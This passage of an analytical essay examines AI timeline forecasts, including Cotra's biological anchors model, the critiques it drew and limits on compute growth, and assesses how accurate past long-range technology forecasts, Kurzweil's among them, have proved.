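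Other figures for training computation are similar or slightly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives growth of four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The rise from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10²⁶ took a little under five years, which is growth of just over fourfold a year.

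Astral Codex Ten puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year. It gives the same number for the actual growth of training computation, so it seems to have mixed up the two figures. Cotra's own inputs give about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, with faster growth before then. The next table shows how much the difference matters. It starts from GPT-3 and assumes constant growth, ignoring her limits on prices, spending and algorithms.

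| Anchor | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2037 |

The faster rate brings the middle anchor forward by 18 years, even with the same threshold. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, Grok-3's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods, which is above the median for the lifetime anchor, the lowest one. Grok-3 did not transform the world, which is evidence against that anchor but does not rule it out, since Cotra gave it a wide range around the median.

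According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's main mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her chief source compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the first had halved every 16 months. She suspected that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than they would on a transformative system, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. The adjustment was reasonable but in the wrong direction. The source's figure would have put the medium-horizon anchor in about 2043, and a threefold yearly gain would have put it in about 2035 even with her other two inputs unchanged.

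The speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the task used to measure it. Matching an old image classifier is now easy, and gains on harder tasks have been much faster. Christiano says in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important by that measure. Software looks more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any computer. "Threefold a year" is therefore an average over particular tasks, and nobody can measure the rate for a system that does not exist yet.

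Cotra spent most of her time estimating how much computing power human-level AI would require. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she put relatively little work into prices, algorithms and spending. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one hardly changes the result. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized the model for using fixed values instead of ranges for important growth rates. That criticism has held up well. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Astral Codex Ten now considers typical, largely because it treated its most doubtful inputs as known.

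### Why fast growth narrows the range of dates

If the possible thresholds span D orders of magnitude and effective computation grows g-fold a year, the dates span

D / log₁₀ g years.

Thresholds seven orders of magnitude apart, roughly the distance from the lifetime anchor to the medium-horizon one, give dates 21 years apart if growth takes three years per order of magnitude. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold a year, and the dates are about six years apart. At that rate, crossing Cotra's 20 orders of magnitude would take 17 years, compared with 60 at the slower rate.

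When computing power grows quickly, an error in the threshold shifts the predicted date less, as it did in Kurzweil's calculation. But fast growth reduces only the uncertainty about which threshold is right, assuming that one of them is. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that some amount of computation within the range would be enough. Slow growth spreads that 60% over 21 years and fast growth over six, but the other 40% stays the same. A narrow range of dates can therefore look like strong evidence for an early arrival when it mostly reflects the speed of growth.

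Forecasters can accept the growth rates and still reject the conclusion of Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* applies the model to superforecasters' estimates of prices and spending, taken from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. With those estimates, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%. The model already used their estimates, so those cannot explain the ninefold difference. Most of the superforecasters evidently did not believe that affordable computation on this scale would produce transformative AI by then.

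Fast growth has the advantage of testing the thresholds sooner. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, it would pass all six median estimates by 2037. If transformative AI had not arrived by then, it would be hard to argue that computation was the main thing missing.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects using the brain as a threshold. He argues that the hardware required for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more about how to build it, while the hardware available rises. At some point the available hardware will be enough, and someone will be able to build it. To find the date, a forecaster would need to know how much researchers will understand in each future year and how much hardware they would need at each level of understanding, and nobody knows either.

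On this view, the brain shows only how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. An engineered system might need far less, or it might need more if engineers know less about intelligence than evolution has built into the brain through trial and error. Yudkowsky points out in his dialogue that if equal computing power were enough, the supercomputers of the time should already have matched a spider's agility and vision. He compares Moravec's approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

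Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make. Her model does include a trend of improving algorithms, which reduces the computing power required over time. On his blog, Cold Takes, he also argues that if the report's growth rates hold, even the computing power in its very high estimates will probably become affordable this century. The anchors then give a rough upper bound on the date, so their exact values matter less.

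This supports the method more than it supports the year 2050. It still assumes that 2020 methods would work if given enough computation. Kokotajlo thought 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough, and says that Cotra gave it about a 50% chance. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, questioned whether the number means anything. An old method may stop improving before it reaches the required level, however much computation it gets, in which case no amount of computation using 2020 methods could substitute for a better method.

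Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, defends the focus on hardware differently. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders of magnitude, so he thinks most of the change has come from hardware. Kosoy objects that a constant number of researchers can still keep improving algorithms. Evidence from chess supports each of them at different levels of play.

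Events since 2020 have not settled the dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and larger training runs had produced much of the progress, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that 2050 was too late, because researchers would look for a faster route if the existing one was going to take 30 years. He was right to expect an earlier date, even though the existing route turned out to be the fast one.

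One partial exception is that, around 2024, companies began to train models that improve their answers by doing more computation while they work on a problem. Astral Codex Ten calls this change too small to count as a new paradigm. But Bio Anchors can't account for it, because it has no input for computation after training. If a model can make up for less training by working longer on each problem, the training threshold is lower.

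Some forecasters no longer use biology to set the threshold. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, still forecasts effective computation, but it uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much is needed for an AI that can replace a company's programmers. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the threshold comes from actual AI systems. The forecast now depends on how well benchmark tasks represent real work rather than on what a brain computes.

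### What could slow the growth?

Growth of tenfold a year uses up money, chips, electricity and data quickly. Suppose a leading training run cost $400 million in 2025 and spending rises 2.5-fold a year. It would reach $300 billion in about 2032. That is about 1% of American GDP, which is Cotra's limit. Chip prices and algorithms could still improve after that. At the current yearly gains of 49% in performance per dollar and threefold in algorithms, effective computation would grow about 4.5-fold a year. But researchers also need computation for their experiments, so slower growth in spending might slow progress in algorithms too. If better algorithms halved the computation required only once every 16 months, effective computation would grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cotra originally assumed.

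Total investment is already growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a February 2026 finding that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growth of about 60% a year. Spending on single training runs can grow faster than this only for a while, by taking a larger share of the total.

Chip supply is another limit. Epoch AI also found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Manufacturers can expand memory production and packaging, so such shortages may delay growth for a year or two without ending it.

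Electricity supply may take longer to expand. Suppose a training site draws 300 megawatts and its demand doubles every year. After five years it would need almost 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Companies can split the training between sites, but they still need new power stations and transmission lines, which often take longer to build than a data centre.

Data could run short too, because language models first learn by predicting text and the supply of good human writing is limited. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better underlying text model than its predecessors. It treats this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from more text prediction than from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score.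 Practice can supply new data, but mostly where a computer can check the answers. Even so, the top score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about the same rate since GPT-5, so weaker returns from text have not yet slowed overall progress.

In 2025 Redwood Research expected the growth of computation to start slowing in about four years. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year until 2029 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2035 instead of 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2041 instead of 2034, and the evolution anchor in 2051 instead of 2037. The slowdown would therefore delay the date by about 4 years for the lowest of these thresholds and about 14 years for the highest. It would also widen the range of dates again, because each remaining order of magnitude would take longer.

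### What if AI speeds up AI research?

AI could also speed up growth by helping to improve algorithms. Tom Davidson added this feedback to Bio Anchors in 2023, and according to Astral Codex Ten it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved the date from 2040 to 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the amount of computation still needed. He acknowledged that the 2.5% figure is hard to base on evidence.

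AI assistance speeds up overall AI progress less than it speeds up individual researchers' work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work that goes into better algorithms, and researchers also need computation to run experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress, and larger training runs and more data provide the rest.

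If 10.7-fold a year is the rate without help from AI, a speed-up of 1.2 raises it to about 17-fold. From late 2026, that would bring the medium-horizon anchor forward by only about nine months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That speed-up is much larger, but it includes every cause of faster progress, such as additional computing power, not just help from AI.

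A constant speed-up is probably the wrong assumption, since better AI should be able to do more of the research. The main dispute is whether the need to run experiments would then limit progress. If testing each new idea takes a large training run, a thousand automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers, and limits on chips and power would slow algorithmic progress too. If they could learn most of what they need from small experiments, algorithms could keep improving quickly even after spending stopped growing. Bio Anchors cannot settle this, because it treats algorithmic progress as a fixed trend, independent of the number of researchers and their computing power.

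## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

The back-tests of cost trends cover products that manufacturers were already selling. To learn how well people predict technologies that do not exist yet, researchers have graded old forecasts against what happened. The share they count as correct runs from 3% to almost 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the studies graded. Even so, several of the studies found that forecasters did better with computing and communication than with physical technology, and were better at predicting which technologies would appear than when.

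### Four graded collections

Grading a whole collection of forecasts keeps people from remembering only the successes. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded 81 military forecasts and reviewed earlier studies. In one of those, Albright checked the innovations that futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 would appear by 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked forecasts about mental health care, and Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that gave a year for a technological event.

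| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright (2002) | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 | 33 years | Judges found that it had happened by 2000 | About 80% in computing and communication, under about 50% in other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) | 18 scenarios from 1981 | 30 years | The scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
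| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Dated technological events | Mostly under 20 years | The event came close to the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti (2018) | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s | 20–30 years | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Fye and colleagues used the hardest test, counting a forecast as right if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was right if the event came between 2007 and 2013, and one for 2020 was right if it came between 2014 and 2026. Forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded less than half as often as shorter ones, even though they were allowed larger errors. By this rule, Drexler's 1986 expectation of assemblers within 30 years became wrong in about 2025.

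A rate of 14% is far lower than we would expect from the cost back-tests. In the five series from Lafond and colleagues, a date forecast 20 years ahead had a typical error of four to nine years. If such errors followed a bell curve, between 50% and 87% of the dates would fall within six years of the truth. For only 14% to do so, the typical error would have to be about 34 years, longer than the 20-year forecast period. More likely, many of the events had not happened at all when Fye and colleagues checked, a kind of failure that can't occur when forecasting the price of something already on sale.

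The test for the military forecasts was much easier. Kott and Perconti, who also worked on the study of small arms, took the forecasts from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. The forecasts included robot scout vehicles and swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if any developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one, even as an experiment, and it didn't have to be widely adopted. A technology forecast for 2020 also counted as a success if it appeared in 2001, so forecasts lost marks only when technologies were late or missing.

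Kott and Perconti helped the forecasters by leaving out statements too vague to grade, but hurt them by removing caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. Two looser measures gave higher scores. Counting every forecast that was at least half right gave 81%, and counting every forecast that pointed to an active and promising area of research gave 89%. Under the second measure, a forecast can count as correct even if the technology doesn't exist. Forecasts of MNT by 2015 would arguably count as correct, given the recent results from Ottawa.

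Much of the gap between 14% and 76% therefore exists because the lower figure measures whether an event happened close to the forecast year, while the higher one measures whether something roughly fitting the description existed by then. The forecasts for 2045 and 2050 are claims about timing, so the lower figure is more relevant to them, although Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

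Parente and Anderson-Parente's result is the easiest to compare with chance. The 1981 forecasters expected nine of the 18 scenarios to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. A guesser's score can't be calculated for the other collections, because nobody can list all the technologies a forecaster might have named. The percentages also leave out technologies that arrived but that nobody in the sample had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider missing a technology just as serious an error as making a false prediction.

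### Information and physical technology

Albright's split between computing and everything else also appears in the military forecasts. Those about information technology (sensors, cyber warfare, and command and control) scored 0.87 on average, while those about physical technology (weapons, vehicles and protection) averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If a score of 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones succeeded, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 samples. If 0.5 counts as a failure, the probability is about one in 29.

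Albright suggested this was because computers and communication equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and forecasters could see that the trend would continue. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were "far from obvious" but suspected differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies.

Albright's explanation, if correct, supports using trends only where a trend exists, so it lends more support to forecasts of AI than of MNT. But the successful forecasts in both studies mostly described better versions of known equipment, such as a sharper sensor or a faster network. A machine that can do nearly all intellectual work is a much larger step, and success in forecasting smaller steps does not guarantee success in forecasting this one.

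### How well did Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts do?

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and several people have graded them. The scores differ so widely that they depend as much on the grading as on the predictions.

| Graded by | Number of statements | Forecast for | At least mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 2009 | 94% |
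| Kurzweil, in 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 | 2019 | 24% |

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong organized volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, reports that 42% of their marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false", with the rest undecided. The companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, reports that 18 people offered to help and nine finished. A separate group, working through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly, marking 30% true and 57% false.

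The forecasts for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, graders rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Several of the worst failures concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had written that phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. Words such as "routinely" and "widely" made these forecasts much harder to meet than they would have been under Kott and Perconti's rule, which required only one working system anywhere.

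The score also depends on how the predictions are counted. Graders found 108, 147 or 172 predictions for 2009 in the same book, depending on how they divided the sentences. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong listed these as two predictions, so Kurzweil got one wrong and one right, although the second was easy to predict. Splitting can also lower his score, because one wrong idea may make several statements that depend on it false.

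Armstrong considers even 30% much better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. That is plausible but hard to check, because when readers asked him what the chance rate was, the discussion produced no way to calculate it. One reader proposed a fairer comparison, in which non-experts mark the predictions they agree with at the start and everyone waits ten years to see which come true. Even that would not fully measure Kurzweil's skill, because coming up with a prediction is harder than agreeing with one.

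### Why did Kurzweil give himself 86%?

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his earlier count of 108 predictions, in which he rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

Kurzweil complains that critics pick out a few failures and ignore the rest. That may be true of some critics, but Armstrong's volunteers graded the whole list of predictions. The gap between his grades and theirs has two other causes.

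Kurzweil interprets his predictions broadly when he judges their accuracy. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counts this as correct because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. His evidence includes a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He gets close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and expects to exceed a dozen by counting each processor core separately. A reader in 1999 would probably not have understood either prediction that way.

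Kurzweil also excuses small errors in timing. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions had not come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a year or two, and he points out that the book gave its forecasts by decade. One of them was a supercomputer that performs 20 quadrillion operations per second. IBM was building such a machine for 2012, while the fastest computer of 2010 was about eight times too slow. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil called it a few years off. Both were describing the same error, because when speed doubles every year or so, an eightfold shortfall takes about three years to close.

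Kurzweil's general defence is that his critics think he is off by decades or centuries, not by a few years. He illustrates this with his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would have been more accurate. This is a reasonable reply to someone who says "never", but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a date. A forecaster who can add a few years after the deadline is making a weaker claim than the one he published.

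There is more than one way to correct for his optimism. Suppose that the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 had typically come true in 2019. They would have been ten years late, but they would also have taken twice as long as he predicted. Over longer periods, these two corrections give very different dates. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. A fixed ten-year delay would move it to 2055, and a doubled wait would move it to 2085. Grading predictions for a single target year cannot show which correction is right. Someone would have to grade the same predictions repeatedly over several decades.

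His accuracy also varies by field. A commenter on Armstrong's post judged that his predictions for 2019 about software, such as live captions and translation apps, did much better than those about hardware and biology. Translation and speech recognition became good enough only in the few years before the deadline. The prediction that chips would be made of carbon nanotubes failed completely, since manufacturers still use silicon. This is one reader's impression, but it fits the pattern in the larger studies.

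### What happened to earlier dates for human-level AI?

Nobody can yet tell whether a forecast of human-level AI for 2045 or 2050 is accurate, but researchers can examine older forecasts, compare groups of forecasters and check predictions about smaller steps.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions differed widely, and the most common ones put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The study's best-known finding was that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about the timing.

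That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. One column apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert opinion, but they read it as recording whether the person was an expert. A researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Grace found five people in both groups: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. This overlap makes it less surprising that the groups looked alike.

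The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it gives no evidence that experts are accurate. It also does not change the spread of dates, and when experts' dates are decades apart, most of them must be badly wrong.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases and finds that experts were generally overconfident. The earliest case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field of AI. Its organizers thought that ten researchers could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts, but these problems took decades. Armstrong and colleagues also judged the predictions in Kurzweil's book surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

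Recent forecasters have more often erred by predicting dates that were too late. Successive AI Impacts surveys have produced earlier dates for the automation of all tasks.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, after ChatGPT and similar systems appeared, and a further five years earlier by the end of 2024. The date for automating all occupations, which was 2164 in the 2022 survey, has also moved earlier.

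Forecasters who already allow for everything they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. Two large moves in the same direction therefore suggest that the respondents of 2016 and 2022 expected too little progress. But three revisions, two of them close together, are too few to justify expecting a third such move. Nobody can tell whether a new date is more accurate than the old one until the event happens or clearly fails to.

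Predictions about smaller advances give firmer evidence because some can already be checked. Survey respondents in 2016 expected machines to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and language models were doing so by 2023. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

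One such surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the tournament's participants also underestimated progress on the other AI benchmarks it scored. Across four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of just under 10%, compared with about 25% for the experts, so knowing the field helped here. The superforecasters' errors also count somewhat against their low estimates for transformative AI, although an AI's success on a mathematics test three years after the forecast is weak evidence about a much larger change decades away.

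### Is the record good enough to learn from?

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, surveyed the record of long-range forecasting. His main finding, as his colleague Holden Karnofsky summarizes it, was that the record is hard to judge. Old forecasts are often vague, and few include a probability, so readers can't tell a confident claim from a passing guess.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing forecasters who were famous for something other than their forecasts. He asked the company Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their non-fiction, collecting 475 files that covered about a third of it. It also rated how difficult each prediction was, from those already generally known to those that no existing trend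 suggested. Cold Takes mentions an offer of $5 for each entry that Arb corrected because of a reader's criticism.

Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein got credit for easy predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

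Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" but not hopeless. He argues that they were guessing without much effort, while recent AI forecasts use surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities. He thinks the possibility of transformative AI this century deserves to be taken seriously even if such forecasts are right only half the time.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. He started from a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists, most of whom had made too few clear predictions to grade. Of those he could score, the author Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu argues that they relied on a few big ideas, above all exponential growth, and knew too little about the technologies to see where those ideas would fail. According to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concludes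 that the overall record is "quite bad" and counts against today's long-range forecasts too.

For contrast, Luu chose some people who had done well. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half were right as written, and seven or eight were right if only the direction counts. Luu also praises internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s for their accurate predictions of how the web would develop. He credits these successes to detailed knowledge and a habit of studying past mistakes. He argues that explicit probabilities don't make modern forecasts safer, because adding them to a weak method doesn't improve the method.

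Neither sample is strong. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory and acknowledges that he may have remembered them because they had been right. Most of them were also looking less far ahead than the science fiction writers. His 7% score for Kurzweil comes from a Wikipedia list that he graded alone, whereas Armstrong's volunteers graded a whole book. Karnofsky has no benchmark for a good score, and he says other people could judge the same predictions differently.

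A 50% record on difficult predictions is a reason to prepare for what a forecaster describes, but a much weaker reason to plan around a particular year. Luu's explanation of why extrapolated growth fails applies directly to dates calculated from trends.

A high score doesn't prove foresight either. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu points out that this approach would never predict a large change until it was almost certain. Self-grading also tends to raise scores. The futurist Andy Hines, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, rated 66% of his team's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct, for a total close to Kurzweil's. Yegge, by contrast, thought Luu and his readers had been too generous to him.

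The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on politics and economics did little better than chance when forecasting more than about five years ahead. Luu suggests that technology may be easier to forecast, since many technology forecasts depend only on whether a trend will last. In 1980 someone could sensibly have predicted that computers would keep getting smaller and faster for decades. Nobody could have predicted the Arab Spring by extending a trend, because it depended on a series of coincidences.

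### The wrong direction or the wrong date

A forecaster can be wrong about what will happen or only about when. Most accuracy scores combine the two errors, even though a forecaster can correct for a late technology by choosing a later date but needs a different theory after predicting the wrong direction of change.

Kurzweil's chess forecast was almost exactly right. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, but it still isn't. Forecasters can also identify a trend correctly but misjudge its consequences. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

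Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) extrapolated the rise in the speed of travel, which had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. Luu counts this among several trends that were about to stop, and airline passengers today fly no faster than most did in 1970. Pessimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s".

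Forecasters who correct for others' errors can overcorrect. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly space flight would develop, so he made his own forecasts much bolder. In 1981 he expected that a fleet of 1990s spacecraft could carry several hundred million people a year, and that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. AI forecasters have underestimated progress since 2022 and may now overcorrect in the same way, by setting their dates too early.

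Before a forecast's deadline passes, readers can partly check it by seeing whether the predicted wait is getting shorter. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he was predicting unlimited life expectancy by 2029, so the wait had grown from ten years to 13. A wait that keeps growing suggests that the process behind the forecast is slower than expected or isn't happening at all. In the AI Impacts surveys, the wait for human-level AI has shrunk. But the wait for MNT also shrank between 1986 and 2006, and the technology did not arrive. A shrinking wait is informative only if something measurable has also changed, as it has for AI.

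Forecasters can make their errors easier to tell apart by giving both an earliest and a latest date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used such dates on 1 January 2018 in his predictions for a long list of technologies. In *Predictions scorecard*, he explains that he gave some events a "no earlier than" year, some a "by" year, and some both. He wrote "not in my lifetime" for events he didn't expect before 2050. He was too cautious if an event comes before its "no earlier than" year, and too hopeful if it comes after its "by" year. The "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right, because most new technologies do not arrive in any given year and these predictions usually hold if nothing happens, whereas a "by" prediction requires somebody to build the technology in time.
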